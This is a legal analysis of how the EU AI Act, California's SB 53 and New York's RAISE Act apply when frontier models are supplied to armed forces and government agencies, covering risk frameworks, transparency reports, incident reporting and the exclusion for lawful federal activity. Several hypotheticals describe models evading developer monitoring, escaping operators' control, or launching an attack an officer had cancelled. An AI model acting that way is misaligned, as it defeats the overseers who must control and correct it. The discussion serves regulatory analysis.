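Supplying an excluded military system that contains a general-purpose model probably does not bring the model under the Act. The exclusion is in the Act, whereas the rule about models inside systems is the Commission's own interpretation, and it would be strange if selling an excluded product made the Act apply. The Commission's stated aim that all general-purpose models used in the Union should comply does, however, support the opposite view.

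### What the Code of Practice requires

If the duties survive, a provider that has signed the Code of Practice must apply its chapter on safety and security to the model that the army uses. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition by one of the chapter's vice-chairs, reproduces the full text. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks:

- the model enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
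- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model;
- the model enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, in which a model strategically distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The text neither names nor exempts governments as users. Its entries on weapons and cyberattacks describe two ways in which a model can add to the risk. It can lower the barriers for "malicious actors", which suggests criminals and terrorists, or it can significantly increase the impact of an attack, whoever carries it out. A developer that equips a military cyber command increases the impact of offensive operations, so on the wording alone, it would have to consider that effect.

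However, a risk is systemic under the Act only if it has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A state's operation against a foreign military network might not meet these conditions unless the tools leaked or the attack spread to civilian systems in Europe. The provider's assessment could reasonably focus more on those possibilities than on the operation itself.

Mass surveillance by a government is not among the four risks. It could still enter the assessment, because signatories must also list other possible systemic risks. The Code's examples include risks to privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes, and risks from "concentration of power". The provider then decides which risks on its list are systemic, and it could leave surveillance out by concluding, for instance, that older and weaker models can do the same work. Its report to the AI Office would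 have to describe how it identified the risks, and the Office could question the reasoning.

The Safety and Security Framework, which covers all of a signatory's models, must include:

- the points in a model's development and use that trigger further evaluations;
- the tiers of risk the company uses, its criteria for accepting a risk, and the safeguards that each tier requires;
- estimates of when its models will reach higher tiers;
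- who is responsible for managing the risks, and how the company updates the framework;
- whether, and by what process, outsiders "including governments" influence its decisions to develop, release or use a model.

The last item would matter if a defence ministry pressed a developer to supply a model early or with fewer restrictions. The Code does not forbid a company from agreeing to such a request, but the company must explain to the AI Office how these requests can affect its decisions. It must also finish its framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and review it every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to doubt the framework is adequate.

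The signatory also writes a Model Report for each model, describing what the model can do, how people have used it and are likely to use it, and the principles the signatory wants it to follow, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message). The signatory must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also provide its evaluation results with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, describe its safeguards and their limits, and attach available reports by outside evaluators.

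Under the Code, the Model Report must also cover the different versions of the model that the company supplies or that anyone uses, and how their safeguards differ. If the company supplied a defence ministry with a version that refused fewer requests, the report would have to describe that version. The company may redact details from the AI Office's copy only where national-security laws that apply to the company require it.

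If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its earlier justification, it must repeat its full risk assessment and update the report before supplying the changed version on the EU market. Removing safeguards for a ministry could easily be such a change. The assessment must also match how the company expects customers to use the model, including the tools it will have. A company that knows its model will control other software on a military network could not rely on tests of the model as a chatbot without tools.

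Companies that haven't signed the Code still face these questions. The Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

### Reporting harm from an excluded use

Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to someone's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Since this definition concerns systems, the AI Office has adapted it for Article 55. The adapted definition covers any incident or malfunctioning of a model that leads to one of those results, as well as serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model or the hardware it runs on.

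The Code sets a deadline for each kind of harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Result of the model's involvement | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
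| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The Code's reporting threshold is lower than California's and New York's, because one death is enough to trigger it even if nobody stole or altered the model's weights and the developer never lost control of the model.

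It is uncertain whether a provider must report harm from an excluded military use. Suppose a defence ministry analyst asks a model to identify a man from intercepted messages, the model confuses him with someone else, and soldiers kill the wrong person. The argument for reporting is that Article 55 places the duty on the provider and makes no exception for particular users. The model malfunctioned, and its error led at least indirectly to a death. The provider would have ten days from learning this to report it.

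The argument against reporting starts with Article 3(49), which defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system. The only system involved is one that the Act excludes when the ministry uses it for defence. The AI Office's definition refers to models, but the Court of Justice could reject that interpretation. A full report would also include the intercepted messages that contributed to the model's error. The wording of Article 55 favours reporting, but a court worried about the effect on military operations would have a respectable legal basis for deciding otherwise.

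The answer may also depend on what went wrong. If the soldiers had killed the man they meant to kill, calling his death an "incident or malfunctioning" would strain the ordinary meaning of the words, even though a model helped to find him. But if a foreign spy stole the model's weights from the ministry's server, the stolen copy could harm people anywhere, so the provider's duty to report the theft should not depend on whether the server belonged to an army or a bank.

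The provider may not know about the incident, because the Act does not require the ministry to tell the provider. The deadlines start only when the provider becomes aware of it. But signatories must look for incidents in police and media reports and make it easier for users and others to report them, so a newspaper investigation into the killing could start the ten-day period even if the ministry said nothing.

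Now that the Commission can enforce the model duties, the dispute about military use could reach a court. The AI Office might, for example, ask a provider to describe the versions it supplies to armed forces. The provider could refuse, relying on Article 2(3), and challenge any resulting decision in the EU's courts. The courts would have to decide whether "AI systems" includes the models inside them.

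## When supplying a model to a US government agency triggers state duties

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to frontier models, not to the products that contain them, so the EU's dispute over systems and models rarely matters under either law. Neither law has the EU's exclusion for military and national-security purposes, so a developer that sells a model to the Department of Defense starts with the same duties as one that sells it to a bank. The sale may also require a new public report, depending mainly on how the developer prepared the model for the agency.

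### Why an agency counts as a third party

Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to "a third party". Neither law defines that term, which in ordinary English means anyone other than the developer, including an agency that buys a model. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is just as general, stating that the developer must post a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties.

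New York's definition of "person" covers only individuals and nongovernmental bodies, but legislators used the word to define who can be a frontier developer, not to define "deploy". This weakens any argument by a company that a government agency cannot be a third party because it is not a person.

Other provisions support the ordinary reading. Under its section 5(d), SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, a clause that would be nearly pointless if sales to federal bodies already fell outside the act. Both legislatures also excluded risk from lawful federal activity, which they would hardly have needed to do if government customers were exempt. New York's act lists exceptions in section 1426 of the text that the New York State Senate published. The list covers Empire AI, a research consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state when they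 do academic AI research, but no government customers.

Most of the duties do not depend on deployment. A large frontier developer's framework must apply to all its "frontier models", released or not, and the developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of them, wherever the model runs. Only the transparency report depends on deployment, either of a new frontier model or of a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

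| What the agency receives | Framework and incident duties | New transparency report | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public model, unchanged | Continue | No | "new" |
| A version fine-tuned for classified use | Continue | If the changes are substantial | "substantially modified" |
| A model that only the government can buy | Apply from training onwards | Yes | "a third party" |

Sales to state and city agencies trigger the same duties, and neither the federal-activity exclusion nor section 5(d) applies to them.

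### The public model, unchanged

Selling a publicly available model to an agency is another deployment, but the developer owes no second report under SB 53 because it published one at the public launch and the model is no longer new. A model released in 2025, before SB 53 applied, probably never needs a report, even if an agency buys it in 2026.

If a developer gives an intelligence agency a finished model for operational use in March and launches it publicly in June, the report is due in March, because the model is new then.

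The agency may also get looser terms than other customers. According to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a third-party copy hosted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor its use restrictions to their public mission and legal authorities, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The developer's transparency report can still be accurate, because both laws require it to list only "generally applicable" restrictions on use.

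The developer still has to be careful how it describes its safeguards. If its report implies that filters block questions about nerve agents in every copy of the model, but it has switched those filters off for an agency, the report could be materially misleading about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. California and New York both forbid such statements unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances.

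It is less clear whether switching off a filter modifies the model. Both laws define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A regulator could argue that this includes the filters around the trained model, so that an unfiltered copy is a substantially modified version. However, both laws also refer to a model "in combination with other software", which implies that the other software is separate. They also classify a model as frontier by the computation used to train it, and a filter adds nothing to that total unless the developer uses it in training. The text better supports this narrower reading, under which a developer could remove every external filter for an agency without having to produce a new report.

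The developer would still have to follow its framework. If the framework promises filters for every model above a certain danger threshold, with no exception for vetted customers, supplying an unfiltered copy would look like a breach. The framework's rules on securing "unreleased" model weights also cover a copy on an agency's server, because weights are still unreleased if the public can only use the model online.

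### A version fine-tuned for classified work

Anthropic's Claude Gov models, announced in June 2025, are the best-known example of a government version. Anthropic developed them in response to feedback from government customers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases AI models exclusive to US national security customers* (2025), the company made the models available only in classified environments and said agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using them. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product as saying the models could run in top-secret settings. SB 53 did not yet apply, so the launch triggered no state duties, but a similar launch now could.

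Using little computation for the fine-tuning would not exempt the developer from the act. Computation from later training is added to that of the original run, so a lightly adjusted copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model. The developer's framework and incident duties therefore cover the classified version, and the developer must produce a report if that version is "substantially modified".

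Neither legislature defined that phrase. Instead, each required a large frontier developer's framework to explain how the company determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". This could mean that the developer sets the test and meets its duty by applying it honestly. It could also mean that the developer must publish its test, but a court can still decide that a change was substantial.

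The wording "the large frontier developer determines" favours the company. But smaller frontier developers, which don't have to write a framework, must also report on substantially modified models, so "substantially modified" must have some meaning that doesn't depend on a framework. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", so a California court would have some reason to reject a test so narrow that hardly any version met it.

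The choice of test matters because governments often want a model that refuses less, and fine-tuning can achieve this without making the model more capable. Such a version might not need a report under a test based on capability, but probably would under one based on risk, since the developer's earlier assessment may have relied on the refusals. The developer could reply that the agency's own lawful use doesn't count as catastrophic risk, but other dangers would remain, such as someone stealing a copy that no longer refuses to help with weapons.

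If a report is due, the developer must publish it on its website even though the public cannot use the model. It could do this by adding a few paragraphs on the government version to the public model's system card, and could redact details for national-security reasons.

If the agency does the fine-tuning itself, the developer must produce whatever report the original model requires, because supplying a model for "modification" counts as deployment. But nobody would have to report on the modified version. A contractor that adjusted the model for the agency would become a frontier developer only if it used more than 10^26 operations of its own, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

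### A model that only the government can buy

Both definitions of "deploy" cover supplying a model to a single third party, and neither requires a public launch. A company that trains a frontier model for one agency and sells it to nobody else must therefore publish a transparency report when it hands the model over. A large frontier developer also needs a framework that covers the model from the training stage.

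The operative text gives little support to the objection that legislators had commercial products in mind. The objection rests on the requirement that the report give a "release date" and a way for members of the public to contact the developer, and on the findings in both laws, which refer to protecting the public. But a government model also has a date on which the agency receives it, and people outside the agency could suffer if someone stole the model or it escaped its operators' control.

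Defence contractors could come under these rules even if they don't offer a chatbot. The revenue test counts all of a group's revenue, not just revenue from AI, so an arms manufacturer that trained one frontier model would probably qualify as a large frontier developer.

Selling through an intermediary does not change much. If a developer licenses a government-only model to a contractor that builds it into an intelligence product, the contractor is a third party and the developer has supplied the model for "combination with other software". The report is due at that point. Delivering the product to the agency later creates no state duty for the contractor, because it did not train the model.

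### Tests, trials and in-house work

Supplying a model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it is not deployment under either state law, so a weapons laboratory could test an unreleased model for months without triggering a transparency report. Agencies test models for developers, and sometimes only they can. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* says that assessing certain catastrophic risks necessarily involves government officials with specialist knowledge.

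The exception covers only evaluation of the model. An agency that uses the model to search its own networks for weaknesses is evaluating the networks, so the developer has deployed the model.

Trial periods are harder to classify. An agency might run a model for 90 days before deciding whether to buy it. If its analysts use old or invented documents and compare the answers with known results, the main purpose is evaluation. If they use the model on live intelligence and act on what it produces, the trial looks much more like ordinary use, even if the contract calls it a pilot. A trial can start as evaluation and become ordinary use. Neither legislature dealt with this. Since the report is due no later than deployment, a cautious developer would have it ready by the day operational work began.

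A commissioned model could stay within the exception for longer, because an agency's engineers may need access during training to specify and correct the model, and that access is for "developing" it. The exception ends once the agency starts using the finished model.

Developers can also do government work without handing over a model. If a company's security-cleared employees run an unreleased model and give an agency only the results, the company could argue that it has made available only the output, so the work is internal use and requires no transparency report. But an agency that sends questions through those employees all day is effectively using the model. "Internal use" is undefined, and the company's position weakens as the agency comes closer to directing each query.

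A large developer would still have to send the state regular summaries of its internal-use risk assessments. California's Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff who specifically need the information, and both states exempt the summaries from their public-records laws. The public would therefore not see in-house work for an agency, and a regulator could see it only if the developer had assessed its risks.

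### New York's link to the state

The RAISE Act is limited to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York State, and this test applies to the model rather than to each sale. If New Yorkers can use a public model, the act covers that model everywhere, so its developer must follow the framework and report incidents even when a US government agency runs its copy in Virginia.

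It is less certain whether the act covers a fine-tuned version. Section 1421 calls it a "version of an existing frontier model", which suggests that it shares the original's link to New York. A developer could answer that the classified version is a separate model, trained in California and supplied only in Virginia. The first reading seems better, because otherwise a company could keep each new version outside the act by choosing where to supply it.

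For a government-only model, the link has to come from the model's own history. Any of the following might be enough:

- engineers in a New York office did part of the development;
- a data centre in the state carried out part of the training;
- the agency runs the model at a base or field office in New York;
- an analyst in New York uses a copy that runs elsewhere.

The analyst's case depends on whether a model is "deployed" where its users are or where its computers are. The phrase "in whole or in part" supports a broad reading. The developer may not know that the analyst exists, because the act does not require an agency with a classified network to disclose where its staff work. The act makes no exception for developers who are unaware of the link to the state, though a court might be reluctant to penalise a company over a fact that the government had kept from it.

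A large frontier developer with a link to New York must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement does not have to identify customers. The developer must renew it when ownership of the model changes, so selling a model outright to an agency would require a new filing, but licensing it would not. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Under SB 53, which has no such limit, the agency's location probably matters little for a developer based in California, because the company writes its framework and publishes its reports there.

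### Government customers in developers' frameworks

Both state laws let the developer decide most of a framework's content, but they require the framework to apply to the developer's frontier models. A framework that covered only publicly released models would therefore not comply with either law. Developers' documents describe their scope in different ways, and some are voluntary policies outside the state laws.

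OpenAI (2026) published its compliance framework on 28 May. It applies to covered models that the company "has deployed externally", which in ordinary usage includes a model on an agency's network. The framework mentions governments only as sources of advice on risk, never as customers, so it neither exempts them nor sets special rules for them. Its cyber category includes significantly increasing the impact of "offensive cyber operations", and isn't limited to operations by criminals. OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But it tailors its safeguards to each deployment, so an agency could receive a less restricted version.

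OpenAI's framework looks narrower on internal use than the state laws require. It covers internally deployed models "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Both states require a framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use, and they list that risk as one example. In-house work for an agency could therefore fall under the state requirements but outside OpenAI's framework.

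Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and keeps its older policy as a voluntary one. The current version of that policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to regular Risk Reports on all "publicly deployed" models and some internally deployed ones. A model that only intelligence agencies can use seems to be neither, although the company may choose to include it. The voluntary reports could therefore omit a deployment that SB 53 covers. This would not breach the act, because the policy is not the framework that the act requires.

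The policy does mention government as a setting for AI, in discussing the risk that a misaligned model with access to sensitive assets could carry out sabotage. This risk is expected to apply first inside AI companies and perhaps later to systems "deployed within government". A designated officer is also responsible for checking major contracts against the policy. The filters that guard against chemical and biological weapons allow exemptions for trusted users, who could include an agency.

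Meta announced an updated framework on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). It promises a "preparedness report" for each closed or open release of a frontier model. It lists "limited deployment" as a separate category, which might fit supplying one agency better than either kind of release. State law would still require a report if the model was new, because the definition of "deploy" does not depend on a company's own categories. Under Meta's framework, new tools or workflows that materially increase dangerous capabilities can also trigger a report, so connecting a model to military software could count even if its weights stayed the same. Meta's reports must also include evidence from earlier deployments "with fewer mitigations applied", which could include a government version with looser safeguards.

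In the framework it updated on 30 December, xAI (2025) declares compliance with SB 53. The framework covers significant risks from the "development, deployment, and release" of the company's models, so it treats deployment as distinct from release. xAI (2026) kept that wording in the version that took effect on 30 June. A sale to an agency is a deployment on any ordinary reading, even if the company never releases the model to the public.

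Google and Microsoft had safety policies before the state laws applied. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework among twelve published examples. The framework a company relies on under SB 53 must cover the frontier models it supplies to government, whatever scope the company chose for its voluntary policy.

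Outsiders will find it hard to check whether a developer has reported on a government version as the law requires. A company that has published no separate report may have broken the law, but it may instead have described the version in the public model's system card or decided that the changes were not substantial, or the model may have used too little computation to count as a frontier model. Outsiders can check a company's decision on "substantially modified" only against the criteria in its framework, which may give little help. In OpenAI's framework, for example, the clearest test for updating a report, a material change in capabilities or risk, applies expressly to models subject to the EU AI Act.

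## The exclusion of lawful federal activity from catastrophic risk

A developer that sells a frontier model to a federal agency must still have a framework and report incidents, but it can leave part of the agency's work out of both. California and New York each exclude three sources of risk from their definitions of catastrophic risk. One is information available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Another is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The remaining exclusion is "lawful activity of the federal government", and neither legislature defined any of those words.

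### What a framework may leave out

Both states define a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a framework need not address risks outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The exclusion also applies wherever else the term appears: in the rules on capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and internal use; the risk summaries in transparency reports; the ban on misleading statements; and, in California, the whistleblower protections.

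The exclusion reaches this far partly because of a late change to SB 53. Amendments of 5 September 2025 merged the bill's separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing six days later. Nearly every duty concerning severe harm then depended on that one definition.

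A developer might fine-tune a model for US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations. The developer would not have to set a threshold for the damage that the Command's lawful operations could do, or explain how it would limit that damage. It would still have to assess what criminals could do with the model if they stole it.

The exclusion saves little testing for a model with many customers, because the developer must still find out whether the model can attack a power grid, regardless of who might order the attack. It matters more for safeguards. A developer that removes a refusal for the Command must consider whether a thief could exploit the change, but not whether the Command's own lawful attacks will become more destructive. The exclusion matters most for a model that only the government can use, because the developer has no ordinary customers whose misuse it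 must plan for.

Some duties don't depend on catastrophic risk. For example, every transparency report must list the model's intended uses, and a developer cannot omit military uses just because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from them.

A company may also choose to cover federal uses in its framework, as OpenAI's arguably does by including offensive cyber operations without limiting them to those by criminals. Breaking a rule on those uses while serving an agency may violate state law, because both states penalise a large frontier developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". The company could argue that a rule about an excluded risk is not part of a framework as the law defines it, even if the rule appears in the same document. An attorney general could answer that the company published the document as its framework and must follow it.

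The attorney general's argument is stronger for a rule that covers both criminals and governments, because that rule manages catastrophic risk regardless of what else it does. A rule that a company wrote only for federal customers is harder to fit into the definition. Cautious companies therefore have a reason to put promises about government work in a separate policy, where breaking them is less likely to violate either act.

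### The four kinds of incident

The exclusion affects only the two kinds of critical safety incident that depend on catastrophic risk.

| Critical safety incident | Depends on catastrophic risk? | If it happens during lawful federal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of weights, or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or bodily injury | No | The developer must report it |
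| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | Yes | No report if the risk came from the federal activity |
| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | No | The developer must report it |
| Deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring | Yes | A report only if the deception shows an increased risk from some other source |

Under this exclusion, a developer may have to report a small accident in a federal deployment but not a far deadlier operation that went as planned, because the theft and loss-of-control categories have no minimum number of victims. If a foreign spy copies a model's weights from an army server and uses them to disable a hospital's computers, injuring one patient, the developer must report the theft. If the army lawfully uses the same model, unsupervised, to attack an enemy power grid and 60 people die, the developer does not have to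 report it.

Neither state defines "loss of control", and its meaning matters more because the federal exclusion does not apply to it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the phrase for cases in which models "operate in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer". A court would probably read it more narrowly, to require that people lost a power they meant to keep, such as the power to call back a military drone. Read literally, the committee's description would also cover a drone that a commander had deliberately set to choose its own targets. The developer would then have to report every death the drone caused, even though the legislature excluded lawful federal operations from catastrophic risk.

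The category for deceptive models covers only deception directed at the developer, so a model that misled only the agency's own staff would fall outside it. Suppose instead that a model on a federal network, without being told to, hides its actions from the developer's monitoring software. Other copies of the model, including those that companies and the public use, probably share the tendency. The incident would then demonstrate increased catastrophic risk well beyond the federal deployment, and the developer should report it.

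The result changes if the agency instructed the model to keep classified material from the developer. The model has still subverted the developer's monitoring, perhaps by deception, but it did so on a customer's lawful order. The exclusion would justify not reporting the episode unless it revealed some wider danger.

### Where the exclusion changes the result

Much military activity would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk even without the exclusion, because most individual strikes and raids cause far less than the required 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. For larger risks, the effect of the exclusion depends on which of the definition's three kinds of model behaviour is involved.

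Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon can count as a catastrophic risk whether or not humans supervise the model, and whether or not the work is a crime. An American laboratory that used a frontier model to design a nuclear warhead would meet this condition, and the warhead could kill more than 50 people. Without the exclusion, the developer would have to treat the government's nuclear programme as a catastrophic risk to assess and reduce. The exclusion would not cover a federal programme to build chemical or biological weapons, because the United States has joined treaties that ban them and has made developing them a federal crime. Research into defences against them can be lawful.

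A model's own conduct counts toward catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack that an officer properly reviews and approves therefore falls outside the definition, whoever carries it out. Neither legislature explained how much review is meaningful. If an officer approves a hundred targets an hour from a list that a model wrote, a court might decide that the review was a formality. Because of the exclusion, developers do not have to answer this question for lawful federal operations.

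Unsupervised use of force by a model counts as a catastrophic risk only if it would be a crime, such as murder, had a human done it. A soldier who kills an enemy soldier in battle under the laws of war does not commit murder, because murder is an unlawful killing. For lawful autonomous force, the exclusion therefore mostly confirms what a developer could probably have argued successfully without it. The exclusion matters much more for cyberattacks, because the definition includes them whether or not they are crimes. An unsupervised model that lawfully shut down an enemy's refineries would be a catastrophic risk unless it belonged to the federal government.

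If a model evades the control of its developer or user, the effect of the exclusion depends on how a court interprets the phrase "risk from".

### Two readings of "risk from"

On the narrow reading, the exclusion covers only dangers that the federal activity itself creates, such as the damage a lawful cyberattack does to its target. If the attacking model escapes its operators' control and spreads to civilian hospitals, that danger comes from the escape, and the developer has to plan for it. On the broad reading, the exclusion covers every risk that arises in the course of lawful federal work, including the escape, because the model would not have been on the network if the government had not put it there.

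The broad reading has some support in the text. The legislatures limited the software exclusion to cases where the model "did not materially contribute to the harm", but required only that federal activity be lawful. A developer could argue that they would have distinguished the government's purposes from accidents that happen in pursuing them if they had wanted to.

I think most readers would conclude that the way the rest of each act works better supports the narrow reading. "Risk from" also introduces the exclusion for public information, which covers only the danger of the information itself. It would not cover a model's escape from its operators while answering a question with information from an encyclopedia. By the same logic, the federal exclusion covers only the danger of the government's activity.

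The incident rules support the same reading. A developer must report a loss of control that injures one person, even during a lawful military operation. It would be strange for a legislature to require that report but let the developer's framework ignore a loss of control that could kill hundreds. In SB 53's findings, as AGORA reproduces them, the legislature also named "loss of control" as one of the dangers that prompted the act. California courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

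Even on the broad reading, the exclusion covers only what the federal government does. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. If a model that a company is building for the Pentagon escapes from the company's computers during training, the exclusion doesn't apply, because the company was training the model. A developer can't exclude everything it does with a model by naming a federal customer in advance.

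The legislative history does little to clarify the wording. The exclusion entered SB 53 with the amendments of 5 September 2025, after the bill had passed the Senate and cleared the privacy committee 10–0. The committee's staff listed it among changes made "to address opposition concerns", in the same item as the exclusion for public information and a rule that lost share value doesn't count as property damage. They gave no reason for excluding federal activity. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, repeats the item without explanation. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 45 votes to 7. The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) shows that the Senate agreed the next day by 29 to 8, eight days after the exclusion was added.

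It isn't clear which opponents wanted the exclusion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which did not request it. But the groups were responding to the bill as amended on 5 September, which already contained the exclusion, so they had no need to ask for it. They did raise national security, out of concern that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the risk summaries that developers send to the state. That concern would not help a court interpret how the exclusion applies to military use.

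The staff wrote that the definition of catastrophic risk follows advice to focus on "marginal risk", the danger that foundation models add to what older technologies such as search engines already allowed. This explains the exclusion for public information. It might also explain the exclusion for federal activity, since government weapons scientists had expert knowledge long before they had frontier models, although the staff did not make that argument. The staff also noted that the international safety report they relied on did not address lethal autonomous weapons, which they described as typically narrow systems built for that purpose. Legislators who read this analysis may have seen military AI as separate from general-purpose models.

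Governor Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047, a year before SB 53, suggests that California did not mean to leave national security wholly to the federal government. In it he disagreed with people who said California "does not have a role in regulating potential national security implications of this technology". But the message was about a different bill, so it is weak evidence of what SB 53's exclusion means.

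New York's legislators took the exclusion's wording from California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley Rein, 2026) explains that the March 2026 amendment aligned key definitions with SB 53's. A New York court trying to determine the exclusion's purpose would therefore probably look to California, where the record is nearly empty. Other legislatures may also adopt the definition of catastrophic risk. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended one "in line with" SB 53's, and any legislature that copied the whole definition would also copy the federal exclusion.

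### What counts as lawful federal activity

The exclusion applies only if the activity is lawful, and the better reading is that this means lawful under federal law, including the Constitution. State law cannot be the test, because California could then cancel the exclusion by prohibiting whatever a federal agency was doing, and the Constitution greatly limits a state's power to control federal operations. It is less certain whether the exclusion applies when Congress has authorised an operation that breaches international law, because American courts do not always treat such a breach as making the operation unlawful under domestic law.

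Small violations raise another problem. An agency might skip a required privacy review before using a model in an otherwise proper operation. On a literal reading, the activity was not lawful, so the exclusion would not apply. The developer's duties would then depend on the agency's internal paperwork, which has no bearing on whether anyone dies. A court could avoid this by asking whether the illegality relates to the danger, as it would if the agency had no authority to attack the target.

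The activity must also be the federal government's. The EU's exclusion covers private contractors through the phrase "regardless of the type of entity", and neither state's law has an equivalent. A contractor that operates a model under an agency's direction, as part of the agency's mission, is probably carrying out federal activity, but it is not when it uses the same model to develop products for other customers, even if the federal government paid for the model.

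The developer first decides whether the exclusion applies, because it writes the framework and chooses what to report. If the state disagrees, only its attorney general can sue for a civil penalty over the framework or a missing report, and a court then decides whether the activity was lawful. A federal legal opinion approving the operation would be useful evidence for the developer but would not bind a state court. The state might also have trouble proving its case if the relevant facts were classified.

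A developer writing its framework is predicting how an agency will behave, but neither California nor New York requires it to investigate the legality of every mission. Catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable", and American courts generally presume that officials act lawfully unless someone shows otherwise. A developer with an ordinary federal customer can reasonably start from the same presumption.

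A developer can't keep presuming that a federal agency's activity is lawful when there is clear evidence that it isn't. For example, a court may have ruled the agency's programme illegal, or the developer's engineers may have seen the agency use the model for something the agency had no legal power to do. Future unlawful use is then foreseeable, and the developer's framework must address it if it could cause catastrophic harm. A good-faith belief that an activity was lawful doesn't in itself protect a developer under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because the good-faith defence in both applies only to the ban on misleading statements.

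A developer may learn that a federal operation was unlawful only long after it happened, which can make it unclear when the deadline for reporting an incident starts. Suppose an unsupervised cyberattack causes $2 billion in damage, the developer accepts the government's assurance that it was lawful, and a federal court rules two years later that it was not. California requires a report within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident". The developer could argue that it discovered an incident only when the court ruled, while the attorney general could argue that it had known about the damage all along.

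New York's wording is slightly worse for developers, because the 72 hours can start before a developer has determined that an incident occurred. A developer that knew the facts but misjudged the law may have missed the deadline. It can reduce this risk by reporting early and explaining why it thinks the exclusion applies. Both states let developers amend incident reports later and exempt the reports from public-records laws.

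California has no regular process for clarifying any of this. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to definitions every year, but only to those of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". By contrast, the text published by the New York State Senate allows DIGIT to adopt rules to implement New York's act, so DIGIT could say what it expects of a developer that relies on the exclusion. It could not abolish the exclusion by rule, but it may recommend that legislators change it in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

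### Five uses of the same model

Suppose the US Air Force plans its attacks with software built on a frontier model, and a lawful attack on an enemy barracks kills 60 soldiers. If an officer meaningfully reviewed the target, the unsupervised-conduct condition is not met. If nobody did, killing enemy soldiers in a lawful attack still would not be murder, and the federal exclusion removes any remaining doubt. The developer does not have to report the attack, and its framework did not have to cover it.

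Next, the software mistakes a civilian shelter for the barracks, and 60 civilians die. A reasonable mistake about a target does not by itself make an attack unlawful. Hitting the wrong building is also an ordinary danger of bombing, so the exclusion probably applies even on the narrow reading. The developer might learn a great deal about its model's weaknesses from the strike and still have no duty to report it to either state.

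But if the officer cancelled the attack and the software launched it anyway, the event is a loss of control, and the developer must report it even if only one person was hurt. If the model evaded the officer's command, the event is also harm from a catastrophic risk on the narrow reading. This second ground adds little to the incident report, but it means the developer should have assessed the danger beforehand under its framework.

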